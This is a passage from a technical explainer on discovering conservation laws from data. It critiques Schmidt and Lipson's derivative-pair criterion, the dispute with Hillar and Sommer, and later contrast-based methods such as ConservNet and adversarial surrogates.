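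Bingo also contains an older module that follows Schmidt and Lipson's criterion. NASA warns that the module "couldn't reproduce the results in the papers" and may not be a correct implementation.

### Air tracks and pendulums

The 2009 experiments used equipment from undergraduate physics teaching. Schmidt and Lipson recorded one car held between two springs and two cars connected by three springs, both on an air track, where cars slide along a rail on a cushion of air, almost without friction. They also recorded a pendulum and a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. The double pendulum moves chaotically at high energies.

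Cameras tracked infrared markers on the moving parts, and software turned the marker positions into distances or angles. Velocities and accelerations came from numerical differentiation. The datasets were small, ranging from 495 recorded states for the two-car track to 1,520 for the double pendulum.

The search kept 2,048 formulas at a time, spread over 32 processor cores. Each formula could have up to 128 operations, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁸ different forms, not counting the choice of constants. Even so, Schmidt and Lipson report that the search took 10 to 15 minutes to find the laws for the single car and the pendulum, and one to two hours for the two-car track. For the double pendulum, the main paper gives 30 hours in one place and 30 to 40 in another, and the supplement gives one to two days.

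Given positions and velocities, the program found an energy law for each system. For the pendulum this was ω² − 19.6 cos θ, where θ is the angle, ω is its rate of change and 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity. The single car and the pendulum are cleaner evidence for the criterion because they have only two variables each. The other two systems have four, and the supplement's formula for such cases is disputed.

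The criterion ignores scale, so it fixes the coefficients in a law only relative to one another. To find out what the coefficients meant, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with random masses and arm lengths and refitted the law to each one. They then ran an ordinary search with each coefficient as the target, looking for an equation that linked it to the masses and lengths. Each search took less than 30 seconds.

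Schmidt and Lipson also sped up the double pendulum search by seeding the starting population with terms from the laws of the pendulum and the two-car track, after swapping in the new system's symbols and randomising the numbers. This cut the search time from 30–40 hours to 7–8 hours. They call this nearly an order of magnitude, though it is closer to a factor of five. The speedup depended on someone knowing which simpler systems resembled the double pendulum.

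### How variables and data steer the result

The program can only write laws in the variables it receives. Given only positions, it cannot express an energy, so it finds a geometric constraint such as the pendulum's circle. Given velocities too, it tends to find energy laws, and when accelerations are added, it tends to find equations of motion. This last shift probably happens because equations of motion can be shorter. Newton's law for the pendulum relates the angular acceleration to sin θ in about six symbols, while the energy takes about eight, so a search that favours short formulas will select Newton's law when accelerations are available.

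The result also depends on which operations the program can use. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine, the program returned ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.704θ⁴ for the pendulum. The last two terms are close to the 9.8θ² − 0.817θ⁴ in the series for −19.6 cos θ. The formula is a good approximation for moderate swings but becomes badly wrong for large ones.

The range of the data had a similar effect even when the program had the right operations. The values of θ and sin θ differ by only half a percent at 10 degrees but by nearly 9 percent at 40 degrees, so a law with θ in place of sin θ fits a recording of small swings almost as well as the exact law does. The program found the full trigonometric law only when the swings reached roughly 40 degrees to either side.

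For the double pendulum, the search could return an approximate law if the data covered only high or only low energies. Given only chaotic, high-energy data, the program returned conservation of angular momentum. This law is not exact, because gravity changes the pendulum's angular momentum, but the effect is small at high speeds and the formula is shorter than the one for energy. Given only slow swings with the two arms moving together, the program returned small-angle formulas with separate energy terms for each arm. It found the exact energy law only when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of data, and that search took several hours.

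Neither wrong answer is trivial. Approximate angular momentum rules out most conceivable motions of the pendulum, and its slopes match the chaotic data. The derivative-pair criterion does not exclude either answer because it compares slopes only at the recorded states. Schmidt and Lipson could see that something was missing because they already knew the energy law. A researcher studying an unfamiliar system might not realise that a second kind of data was needed.

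Adriazola and colleagues test how far a law extends by finding as many independent invariants as they can in a small region of states, then enlarging the region in steps to see which ones survive. This method requires knowing the rates of change throughout the larger region, which a single recording doesn't provide.

### The jump in accuracy and the final choice

For each system, the program returned about ten formulas, the most accurate it had found at different lengths. Schmidt and Lipson measured accuracy on data withheld from the search. The Pareto front of accuracy against length tended to have a "cliff", and they say that the formula at the top was an exact physical law in all their experiments. For the double pendulum, that formula had 32 nodes, and formulas almost twice as long were only marginally more accurate.

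The jump occurs because a formula that lacks a term the law needs gets some slopes wrong, and tuning its remaining numbers can't correct all of them. Adding the last missing term reduces the error to what comes from noise and from estimating the slopes. After that, a longer formula can only fit this remaining error. Schmidt and Lipson found that the longer formulas in their simulations were the exact law plus extra terms with very small coefficients.

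The jump isn't always sharp, though. It was less distinct for a simulated version of the two-car track, which Schmidt and Lipson attribute to the many terms in the system's energy equation and to polynomials that approximate it well. The claim about all their experiments also fits poorly with the runs on chaotic data alone, where the program converged on angular momentum.

A person picked the law from the list. Many of the ten formulas were approximations or elaborations of a single law, but some were different in kind, and the double pendulum's list included both energy and angular momentum. In Physics World's *Algorithm discovers physical laws* (2009), Lipson says that humans are still needed to choose the data and the building blocks, and to "give meaning to the results". Schmidt and Lipson (2010) made a stronger claim in *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*,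 where they wrote that their method finds "only the exact and symbolically meaningful invariant relations". Lipson's 2009 description is the accurate one, because their own paper reports small-angle formulas, approximate angular momentum and a final selection by hand.

Taking the formula at the jump could have replaced the manual choice and would probably have picked the same laws. But the evidence for this rule comes from systems whose laws appear in textbooks.

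### Noise and sparse data

Comparing slopes means differentiating measurements, which magnifies their errors. Suppose a camera records a position every 0.01 seconds with an error of up to 1 millimetre either way. Two successive errors can differ by 2 millimetres, which gives a velocity error of 0.2 metres per second when divided by 0.01 seconds. Differentiating again to get the acceleration can give an error of 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration due to gravity.

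Schmidt and Lipson reduced the problem by smoothing. They fitted a low-order polynomial to each sample and its nearest neighbours, then differentiated the polynomial. In tests on a simulated two-car track, noise still lengthened the search or, when strong enough, hid the law entirely. The noiseless simulations of the two-car track and the double pendulum needed about a tenth as much computing as the real recordings.

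Programs that recover equations of motion still have difficulty with differentiation. According to *WGFINNs* (2026), even minor noise can make identification fail completely when the signal is weak. One remedy is a weak formulation, which avoids differentiating the data. The program multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth function of time that is zero at both ends of an interval, then integrates over that interval. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the noisy measurements to the smooth function, which, according to *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026), makes the calculation much more robust to noise.

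This remedy does not carry over to derivative pairs. Integration by parts cannot remove the derivatives from x'/v' because one of them is in the denominator. It does work on the original condition, before the division, but that leaves only the requirement that f keep the same value along the trajectory. This is a direct criterion, and the constant 5 satisfies it perfectly. The division excludes constants, but it also makes the measured derivatives hard to avoid.

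Sparse data cause trouble even without noise. Chen, Zhong and Tan (2018), in *Comprehensive Learning Gene Expression Programming for Automatic Implicit Equation Discovery*, tested a score that added the slope error to the average squared distance from zero. They ran it 30 times on each dataset:

| Curve | 500 points | 100 points | 20 points | 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 30 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
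| Hyperbola | 30 | 30 | 29 | 0 |
| Elliptic curve | 20 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

Geometry explains the complete failure at six points. If six points are evenly spaced around a circle, the line between two neighbours is 30 degrees off the direction of the circle at either point. With 100 points, the error is less than 2 degrees.

Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method that uses no slopes, and it found the circle in all 30 runs with only six points. Their results for the slope-based score are also worse than the original results on dense data. Schmidt and Lipson report success in all 20 of their trials on an elliptic curve and on a sphere, while Chen and colleagues never found the sphere in 30 runs with either method. The two teams used different search programs and different versions of the score, so the gap doesn't show which result is more typical. It suggests that the original papers'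 near-perfect record depended on more than comparing slopes.

### A formula that memorises the slopes

Even perfect slopes leave one loophole, which is Ruijter's product of tangent lines. For the two states in the first table, the tangents to the circle are 1.2x + 1.6v − 4 = 0 and 1.6x − 1.2v − 4 = 0, and the product is

h = (1.2x + 1.6v − 4)(1.6x − 1.2v − 4)

At (1.2, 1.6), the first factor of h is zero and the second is −4. By the product rule, the derivatives of h there are −4 times 1.2 and −4 times 1.6, so the implied slope is −1.6/1.2, or −1.33, which matches the data. The same calculation at (1.6, −1.2) gives 0.75, which also matches, so h gets a perfect score of 0, the same as the energy. A third reading, at (−1.2, −1.6), rules h out because the true slope there is −1.33 and h implies 0.18.

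Adding a third tangent line to the product would restore the score, and each further reading could be fitted with another line until the formula reached the program's size limit. In a formula written as a tree, each factor takes nine nodes and each multiplication between factors takes one more, so memorising N points takes about 10N − 1 nodes. By this rough count, Schmidt and Lipson's limit of 128 operations leaves room for about 12 points. Their program scored formulas on subsets of 128 points, far too many to memorise in this way.

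The limit can also exclude the right answer. Ruijter capped his formulas at 20 nodes, and his program failed on three of its 23 test datasets because the correct relation needed more.

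## The dispute over systems with more than two variables

The derivative-pair criterion is sound for two variables, but the 2009 paper's best-known result, the energy law of the double pendulum, has four (two angles and their rates of change). Schmidt and Lipson published a longer formula for such systems. Two researchers in Berkeley soon objected that this formula gives every candidate a perfect score.

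Hillar and Sommer (2009) made the objection in a four-page note, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. They also submitted a technical comment to *Science*, which rejected it. In 2012 they posted their case online.

### The published formula

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, introduce the problem with the sphere x² + y² + z². When a point moves over a sphere, a change in x comes with changes in y and z, so they argue that the derivative of f with respect to x must allow for those changes too. The chain rule does this by adding a term for each variable that depends on x. They don't add every such term. With three variables they assume that one pair depend on each other, with four variables two pairs, and they call this choice the variable pairing. If x and y are the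 pair, the derivatives are

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)·(dy/dx)
δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)·(dx/dy)

where dy/dx and dx/dy are slopes measured from the data. The slope that the candidate implies is the second derivative divided by the first, and the score, equation S8 in the supplement, is

score = min over pairings of −(1/N) · Σ log(1 + |dx/dy − (δf/δy)/(δf/δx)|)

The minimum keeps the worst result from the different pairings. Otherwise this is the two-variable score with new derivatives in it.

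### Why every formula passes

Hillar and Sommer's proof takes one line. Multiplying δf/δx by dx/dy turns its first term into (∂f/∂x)·(dx/dy). In its second term, the two measured slopes cancel, leaving ∂f/∂y. The sum is δf/δy, so the ratio of δf/δy to δf/δx is dx/dy for any f, and the score compares the measured slope with itself.

A meaningless candidate shows this in numbers (an illustrative calculation, not from any source). Let a point on a sphere of radius 3 pass through (1, 2, 2) with x rising at a rate of 2, y falling at 2 and z rising at 1. The measured dx/dy is 2/(−2), or −1, and so is dy/dx. Take f = x + 3y + z, which has nothing to do with the sphere. Its partial derivatives are 1, 3 and 1, so

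δf/δx = 1 + 3·(−1) = −2
δf/δy = 3 + 1·(−1) = 2

and the implied slope is 2/(−2) = −1, a perfect match. Changing the 3 to 300 gives −299 and 299, and the same −1. Only formulas for which both derivatives are zero, such as constants, escape, because they give 0/0.

Schmidt and Lipson's supplement contains a worked example that should have exposed the problem. They take the energy of the double pendulum, pair the two angles, write out both derivatives, including the sines and measured slopes, and divide. A large common factor cancels, leaving the measured slope of one angle against the other. They present this as confirmation that the energy law predicts the data, but Hillar and Sommer point out that the same cancellation would have happened with any other function.

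The example is even weaker than they say. To keep it short, Schmidt and Lipson removed the coefficients from the energy, leaving

ω₁² + ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − cos θ₁ − cos θ₂

For a double pendulum with weights at the ends of weightless arms, no choice of masses and lengths makes all five coefficients equal, because equal coefficients on the first three terms force the fourth to be twice the fifth. (This calculation also comes from neither side.) No such pendulum conserves this quantity, yet the quantity matched the data exactly.

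### What the program may have computed

The supplement's curves show a jump in accuracy at the energy law, so the search can't have given every formula the same score. If every formula had scored zero, the program would have ranked them by length alone and returned the shortest ones.

Schmidt may have explained this in a reply. W. Langdon's genetic programming bibliography attaches a cross-reference labeled "Schmidt:2009:rebuttal" to the 2009 note. But *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Michael D Schmidt* lists nothing under the heading for miscellaneous works, and no readable copy of the rebuttal could be found. This section therefore relies on Schmidt and Lipson's supplement and 2010 chapter for their side of the dispute.

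Hillar and Sommer suspect that the program used ordinary partial derivatives, as in the two-variable case, without the chain-rule terms. Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter seems to support this. They give only a plain ratio of derivatives, and credit it with their successes on the sphere and on a spring pendulum (a weight swinging on a spring).

Ordinary partial derivatives have trouble explaining those successes, though. With three variables, the condition for an invariant gains a third term:

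(∂f/∂x)·x' + (∂f/∂y)·y' + (∂f/∂z)·z' = 0

Conservation makes the whole sum vanish, but not any two of its terms. For the correct sphere equation at the state above, the terms are 4, −8 and 4. The plain ratio ignores the third, so the correct equation implies a slope of −2 where the data give −1. (Fitting a plane to neighbouring points, as the chapter does for shuffled data, would get round this for the sphere, because z can then be held fixed.)

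The double pendulum has the same difficulty. Suppose both masses and both arm lengths equal 1, with the upper arm horizontal, the lower arm hanging straight down and both turning at a rate of 1. By the equations of motion, the lower arm's angle and rate of rotation are then both increasing at a rate of 1, so the slope in the data is 1, but the plain ratio for the exact energy law is −1. No two of the four variables satisfy the condition by themselves at that state. Hillar and Sommer's guess therefore explains the result for the two-car air track, where each car's position and velocity form a self-contained pair, but not the double pendulum result that made the paper famous.

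The supplement allows another reading, which neither side states explicitly: the pair of variables in the ratio can differ from the pair that depend on each other. For example, the ratio can still be dx/dy while z depends on x. For the sphere, δf/δx is then 2 + 4·(1/2) = 4 and δf/δy is the ordinary 4, which gives −1 once the minus sign is restored. This version includes all three terms of the sum, so it tests conservation. The table compares the three methods at the same state, again as an illustrative calculation.

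| Method | x² + y² + z² | x + 3y + z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope in the data | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary partial derivatives, with minus sign | −2 | −3 |
| y depends on x, as in the supplement's example | −1 | −1 |
| z depends on x, with minus sign | −1 | −2 |

Only the last method accepts the correct equation and rejects the meaningless one. It also accepts the double pendulum's energy when each angle is paired with its own rate of rotation.

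Two remarks in the supplement fit this reading. Schmidt and Lipson say that some choices of variables and dependent pairs give relations that are harder to simplify but still numerically exact, which would be odd if every choice cancelled in one line. They also say that keeping the worst pairing gave the best results. That makes sense if some pairings accept every candidate equation and others reject the bad ones, since the worst score then comes from a pairing that can reject. This reading requires absolute values, because the useless pairing matches the data with a plus sign and the useful ones with a minus. The supplement lists absolute values as an option.

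This is still a guess about a program. The supplement works through only the useless calculation, and a programmer who followed it would build a criterion that rejects nothing. NASA's trouble reproducing the published results may have a similar cause. The formula nevertheless remains the standard reference. *A Review of Data-Driven Discovery for Dynamic Systems* (2022) refers readers to the supplement for systems with more than two variables.

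### The missing minus sign

The printed two-variable formula is missing a minus sign, which changes which expressions score well. Without it, the implied slope on the spring's circle is v/x for x² + v² and −v/x for x² − v², and the slope in the data is −v/x. The printed criterion therefore gives a perfect score to x² − v², even though its value changes from −1.12 at the state (1.2, 1.6) to 1.12 at (1.6, −1.2). At those two states the energy scores −1.11, which is worse than the −0.70 of the near-constant 1/(100 + x²).

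Up to a constant factor, the winner is the spring's Lagrangian, which for simple systems is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. A Lagrangian changes along a trajectory, but it is still useful because physicists can derive the equations of motion from it. The total energy, written in terms of positions and momenta, is the Hamiltonian. In their 2009 paper, Schmidt and Lipson count Lagrangians among their discoveries and acknowledge that Lagrangians "are not invariant".

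Schmidt and Lipson changed the sign deliberately, using variations of the score with negation or absolute values "to vary the types of law equations we search for". They justify this by saying that only the line through each data point matters, not the direction of travel along it. This argument fails because reversing direction flips both Δx and Δy and leaves their ratio unchanged, while negating the ratio gives the mirror image of the line. With absolute values, x² + v² and x² − v² tie, so a user who wants a conserved quantity has to check separately that the top-scoring expression is constant.

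Hillar and Sommer show that the altered sign finds a Lagrangian only when the kinetic energy is a plain sum of terms like ½mv². It can't find the double pendulum's Lagrangian, because that system's kinetic energy also contains a product of the two rates of rotation. A caption in the supplement still calls the double pendulum's formula both "the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian", which is impossible because the potential energy has opposite signs in the two. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015) note in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* that Schmidt and Lipson dropped the claim about Lagrangians from their later chapter.

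### Was physics built in?

The 2009 abstract says that the program made its discoveries "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer think this is false, because the working criterion has a law of physics inside it. With the minus sign, they say, it encodes a consequence of Hamilton's equations, which give the rates of change of position and momentum as slopes of the energy. With the other sign it encodes Newton's second law. (Their version of Newton's law has lost a minus sign as well.)

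For two variables and the correct sign, the charge that the criterion assumes knowledge of physics is wrong. Hamilton's equations imply the condition it tests, but the chain rule also implies it for any conserved quantity in any system. A search using the same criterion also finds the equation of an elliptic curve, which involves no forces.

The criticism is fair for the sign that finds Lagrangians. The expression with that sign is zero for the spring because force equals mass times acceleration, not because of a rule of calculus. A user who flips the sign is therefore asking for formulas that obey this law.

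With more variables, the answer depends on which test the program used. Suppose it tested ordinary partial derivatives pair by pair on two equal weights joined by a spring and floating freely. Their total momentum, v₁ + v₂, is constant because each speeds up exactly as the other slows down. It passes a test that pairs the two velocities and fails one that pairs a weight's position with its velocity, while the reverse is true of the energy. Someone who decides to pair each position with its own velocity has therefore supplied some mechanics and also chosen which law can score best. If the program instead included all the terms, it tested only conservation, and the charge is again wrong.

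Either way, "no prior knowledge" is too strong. People chose the variables and the operations, and set the sign according to the kind of law they wanted. The experiments can support the narrower claim that nobody gave the program a force law or an equation of motion. That is still a considerable achievement, but it may not have been quite the first of its kind. Schmidt told Communications of the ACM that no computer had previously gone "directly from data to a free-form law". Hillar and Sommer complain that the paper did not cite 1987 work by Crutchfield and McNamara, who had looked for equations of motion in series of measurements.

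### The critics' own scores

Hillar and Sommer recommend putting the physics in openly, with one score for Hamiltonians and another for Lagrangians. For a single weight, the first measures how far a candidate H is from satisfying

∂H/∂v = x' and ∂H/∂x = −v'

and the second measures how far a candidate L is from satisfying the Euler-Lagrange equation

d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂x = 0

For the spring's Lagrangian, (v² − x²)/2, this becomes v' + x = 0, which is the spring's force law. Both scores average a logarithm of the errors, as before, so a perfect score is 0. The following values are illustrative calculations for the states (1.2, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.2).

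| Formula | Hamiltonian score | Lagrangian score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (x² + v²)/2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| x² + v² | −1.34 | −1.88 |
| (v² − x²)/2 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.34 | 0 |
| xv | −1.24 | 0 |

The Hamiltonian score rejects a constant because its slopes are all zero, which doesn't match the motion of the weight. The score also determines the scale of the function, which the derivative-pair criterion leaves open. But it penalizes errors in scale so heavily that twice the energy scores no better than a constant such as 5.

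That strictness causes trouble with several masses. The equation ∂H/∂v = x' holds in this form only if velocity and momentum are the same number. Dividing the energy by the mass makes them equal for one car, but no single division works for two cars of different masses. The score would therefore reject the true energy of Schmidt and Lipson's two-car track unless someone had first converted the velocities into momenta, which requires knowing the masses. The double pendulum is harder to convert, because the momentum for each angle depends on both rates of rotation. Hillar and Sommer say that their scores need "canonical or generalized coordinates", but generalized coordinates, such as the pendulum's angles, aren't enough without the matching momenta.

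Their only test used the 2009 recording of a single oscillator, the simplest system. They varied the three coefficients in αv² + βxv² + γx², and the Hamiltonian score peaked at α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3, which gives a correct form for the energy. Ordinary partial derivatives scored best at the same values.

The Lagrangian score has the same defect that started the dispute. A constant scores perfectly on any data because all its derivatives are zero. The expression xv also scores perfectly. Its derivative with respect to v is x, which changes at the rate v, and its derivative with respect to x is also v, so the difference is zero however the weight moves. The same holds for any function of x multiplied by v. Minimising this score therefore wouldn't favour the Lagrangian over the number 5. Hillar and Sommer don't mention this defect.

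### How later programs exclude the constant Lagrangian

Researchers who train neural networks to represent Lagrangians have encountered this problem repeatedly. *Training Structured Mechanical Models by Minimizing Discrete Euler-Lagrange Residual* (2021) warns that a constant Lagrangian has zero error on all trajectories, and *Learning Forced Multibody Dynamics on Lie Groups* (2026) gives the same warning about nearly constant ones. Both base their remedy on the mass matrix, which describes how the Lagrangian curves as the velocities change. For a single weight, the matrix is just the number ∂²L/∂v², which is 1 for (v² − x²)/2 and 0 for both the constant and xv. The 2021 method requires the matrix to be positive definite, which for a single weight means greater than zero, while the 2026 method penalises a determinant too close to zero.

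Other networks use the Lagrangian to predict accelerations, which requires dividing by the mass matrix. A constant Lagrangian then produces 0/0, much as it does under the derivative-pair criterion. Near-zero values in the matrix can also ruin the training of a network that is approaching a good answer. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) adds a penalty to prevent this. The penalty applies to negative values but tolerates zeros, because some valid descriptions of a system have a mass matrix that can't be inverted, and a stricter penalty would exclude these correct Lagrangians along with the trivial ones.

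Hills and colleagues had already found a different solution for a formula search. Their score starts from the Euler-Lagrange error and adds a normalisation term, which stops the search from shrinking a formula towards zero, as in 10⁻¹⁰⁰θ. To exclude formulas like xv, they use a control trajectory, an invented motion at a constant speed of 0.1 that the real system would not follow. A good candidate has to satisfy the Euler-Lagrange equation on the real data and violate it on the control, whereas the number 5 and xv satisfy it on both. Another factor keeps the control error near 1, because otherwise a formula that fits the data badly could still score well by fitting the control much worse.

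This search found the textbook Lagrangian for a simulated Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches, in under five seconds on a laptop, with coefficients correct to the sixth decimal place. It also produced accurate forecasts for a pendulum, a double pendulum and two other systems. But the pendulum formula failed for swings of other sizes until Hills and colleagues trained it on several trajectories. The choice of control also matters, because the control would penalise the correct Lagrangian for an object with no forces on it, which does move at constant speed.

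Offen (2024), in *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs with convergence guarantee*, gives the idea a mathematical basis. Lagrangians like 5 and xv, which he calls null, fit any motion but "cannot discriminate curves that are not motions". One of his conditions requires the Euler-Lagrange expression to take a chosen non-zero value at a single combination of position, velocity and acceleration that the system cannot produce. For the spring, this could be a weight at rest at x = 0 with an acceleration of 1, where the expression is 1 for the true Lagrangian and 0 for the null ones. Offen proves that the condition loses no generality, because any valid Lagrangian whose expression is non-zero at that point can be rescaled to meet it. He also proves that, unless the system has a second, essentially different Lagrangian, every candidate that fits all the motions in a region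 is either null or free of the mass-matrix problem throughout it, so one impossible motion is enough to tell which.

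## Contrast criteria and the collapse of neural networks

Neural networks that search for invariants directly can satisfy their training condition with a constant, as can networks that learn Lagrangians. A neural network is in effect a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps to lower a score called the loss. If the loss measures only how much the output varies along trajectories, training tends to end in collapse, where the network gives the same output for every state. Most remedies are contrast criteria, which also require the output to vary elsewhere, such as between trajectories or on altered data.

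### Why constancy alone leads to collapse

Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, write the simplest loss as

loss = Σ Var(F)

where F is the network's output, Var is its variance over the states of one trajectory, and the sum runs over all trajectories. They prove that this loss reaches its minimum of zero when F has a single value on each trajectory. The energy meets that condition and so does a constant.

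The loss is equally low for a constant and a true invariant, but the constant is much easier to reach. Suppose a network computes w(x² + 2v²) for a weight on a spring, where w is adjustable. The loss is the variance of this output on the circle of radius 2, which is 2w². Training lowers it by shrinking w, and with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.6. After ten steps the loss has fallen by a factor of more than 25,000, although x² + 2v² is still not conserved. Ha and Jeong point out that any standard network can similarly reduce its weights to zero, so that its output no longer depends on its input.

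When a network was trained this way on artificial data with a known invariant, the loss fell to zero early in training on both the training and test data, but the output was nearly constant and did not follow the invariant. Testing on held-out data normally detects a network that has memorised its training examples, but it does not detect collapse, because a constant output remains constant on new trajectories.

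### Variance within and between trajectories

One remedy is to divide the variation within trajectories by the variation between them:

ratio = (average variance within trajectories) / (variance of the trajectory averages)

A low ratio is good. The table gives illustrative calculations for full cycles on the circles of radius 2 and 1.

| Formula | Within | Between | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
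| x² + v² | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| x | 1.25 | 0 | infinite |
| 1/(1000 + x²) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.9 |

The energy is 4 on one circle and 1 on the other, so it gets a perfect score. The position x averages zero on both circles, so its denominator is zero. The near-constant's tiny variance doesn't improve its score, because its denominator is tiny too. As with derivative pairs, the program has to treat 0/0 as a failure.

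Statisticians have long used the inverse of this ratio. Fisher's linear discriminant is the combination of measurements that varies most between known groups relative to its variation within them. Teichner, Meir and Margaliot (2024), in *Analysis of the Identifying Regulation with Adversarial Surrogates Algorithm*, note that such ratios are generalized Rayleigh quotients. Multiplying a candidate by a nonzero number leaves these quotients unchanged, and for linear formulas a standard matrix calculation finds the minimum.

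Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, uses a constraint instead of a denominator. It looks for a function y of the measurements that changes as slowly as possible:

minimise the average of (y')², with average y = 0 and average y² = 1

Each further function must also be uncorrelated with the ones already found. The unit-variance constraint excludes constants, since no rescaling can give a constant a variance of 1. On the two circles, the energy becomes (x² + v² − 2.5)/1.5. This is 1 on the larger circle and −1 on the smaller, so its rate of change is zero. The rescaled position is x/√1.25, and its average squared rate of change is 1.

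Both methods reward anything that identifies the trajectory. If a laboratory warms up slowly over a day of experiments, the thermometer reading is nearly constant within each run but differs between runs. A column containing the run number would get a perfect score.

A flexible network can also construct such a label by memorising which states belong to which trajectory. Ha and Jeong observed this in a Siamese network, a rival design that learns to judge whether two states come from the same trajectory. In one trial it judged 99.75 percent of the test cases correctly, and its output had a correlation of 0.998 with the true invariant. In the next trial, with the same settings, it judged all the training cases correctly but only 50.03 percent of the test cases, which is no better than guessing, and the correlation was 0.154.

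Test data expose that failure, but they don't help when every recording is short. As another illustrative calculation, suppose each recording of the spring lasts 0.2 time units instead of the 6.28 of a full cycle. Then x falls from 2 to 1.96 in one run and from 1 to 0.98 in the other, and the ratio for x drops from infinity to about 0.0004. New recordings of the same length from the same starting points would give the same result.

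If every run starts from rest at x = 2, the ratio for the energy is 0/0, just as it is for the number 5.

### Noise as the contrast

Ha and Jeong's own network, ConservNet, can learn from a single trajectory because it compares the recorded states with randomly disturbed copies of them. Its loss for each trajectory is

loss = Var(F(state)) + |Q − Var(F(state + noise))|

where Q is a positive number, set to 1 in their experiments. The first part asks for a constant output on the real states. The second asks the output to vary by a fixed amount once noise has moved the states off their trajectory. Without a fixed target, the network could lower its loss forever by making its outputs on the noisy states larger and larger.

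A constant has zero variance on both sets of states, so its loss is Q. Ha and Jeong prove from the derivatives of the loss that this cannot be a minimum. A shorter argument, not taken from their paper, uses the formula ax, where a is a small number. Independent noise with variance s² in x raises the variance of this formula from a²Var(x) to a²(Var(x) + s²), so the loss is

a²Var(x) + Q − a²(Var(x) + s²) = Q − a²s²

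which is less than Q. A network that has collapsed can therefore always improve by starting to respond to one of its inputs.

The proof rules out a constant but does not guarantee that the network will find an invariant. For example, x is not an invariant, but it has a lower loss than a constant. On the circle of radius 2, with noise spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the lowest possible losses are 0 for a multiple of the energy, 0.89 for a multiple of x and 1 for a constant. If a system has no invariant, ConservNet will still produce an output that varies. Ha and Jeong report that strong overfitting is then a sign that the system has no invariant, with a loss that falls on the training data but not on the test data.

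ConservNet was tested on five simulated systems with 2,000 training states each, where comparable studies typically used more than 10,000. Its output had a correlation above 0.9 with the true invariant whether the data came as 2 long trajectories or 100 short ones. For one artificial system, a polynomial fitted to the output was about 0.31x₁ − 0.92x₂x₃ + 0.15x₄², close to 0.3 times the true invariant, x₁ − 3x₂x₃ + ½x₄².

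The evidence from a real double pendulum is weaker. ConservNet trained on 654 states from one trajectory, and its output stayed steady for the remaining 1.6 seconds of the recording. A single trajectory provides no second energy level for comparison, so the claim that the network found the energy rests on a visual resemblance between maps of its output and maps of the energy formula.

Contrast with noise also admits a trivial invariant when some variables are redundant. If the data give a pendulum bob's horizontal and vertical positions, X and Y, as well as its velocity, then X² + Y² is constant on every trajectory but changes when noise is added. A suitable multiple of it gets a perfect score, so the network can learn only the length of the rod. Comparing trajectories would exclude this answer, because it has the same value on all of them.

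When a system has several true invariants, their scales can affect which one ConservNet finds. For a planet's orbit, it found the angular momentum, and it found the energy only when Ha and Jeong supplied orbits that all had the same angular momentum. They suspect that the noise term favours steep functions, since the angular momentum in their data ranged from −2 to 2 and the energy only from −0.2 to 0.2.

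### Shuffled data as the contrast

Biologists have a related problem, which is to find out what an organism keeps steady. Teichner, Shomar and colleagues, in *Identifying regulation with adversarial surrogates*, developed a method for this that compares real measurements with surrogate data, an altered version of the same measurements. A later paper, *Identifying dynamic regulation with machine learning using adversarial surrogates* (Teichner, Brenner and Meir, 2025), summarises the idea: the right combination of variables is stable over time, and shuffling its components harms that stability as much as possible. The score for a formula g is

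ratio = Var(g on real data) / Var(g on surrogate data)

For the spring, a program can make surrogates by pairing the position at one moment with the velocity at another. On the circle of radius 2, the energy has a spread of 0 in the real data and 4 in the surrogates, where a large x no longer comes with a small v, so its ratio is 0/4, or 0. The position x has a ratio of 2/2, or 1, because shuffling does not change the spread of a single variable. The product xv has a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5, and a constant has a ratio of 0/0. (These figures are illustrative.) The method needs only one energy level, so it can identify the energy even when every run starts from x = 2.

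Shuffling can produce states that the system could never reach, and a formula can score well just by detecting them. Teichner, Brenner and Meir give the example of heart rate, which can only change so fast. Shuffled readings contain impossible jumps, so a formula that is zero for every possible change and non-zero for impossible ones gets a perfect ratio. For the spring, a formula could equal 1 when x and v are both above 1.5 and 0 otherwise. No state on the circle of radius 2 meets this condition, because x² + v² would be above 4.5 instead of equal to 4, but some shuffled states do. The formula excludes only one corner of the plane, much as the near-constant excluded only a strip around x = −100.

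The word "adversarial" refers to the remedy, in which the program reweights the surrogates after each round until the current formula has the same distribution on them as on the real data. The corner formula is 0 on all the real data, so this step removes every surrogate in the corner. The formula's score is then 0/0, and the program has to find a different formula in the next round. The rounds continue until the formula stops changing.

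The same step also removes the true invariant's advantage, so the program might not choose it. In 2024, Teichner and colleagues worked out when it will, for linear formulas and normally distributed noise. Suppose measurement noise gives the true invariant a variance of σ², the real data has a variance of 1 in every direction at right angles to it, and the surrogates start with a variance of s² in every direction. After reweighting, the true invariant's ratio is σ²/σ², or 1, and the ratio in the other directions is 1/s². The true invariant is therefore the best choice only if s² is less than 1, meaning the surrogates are less spread out than the real signal.

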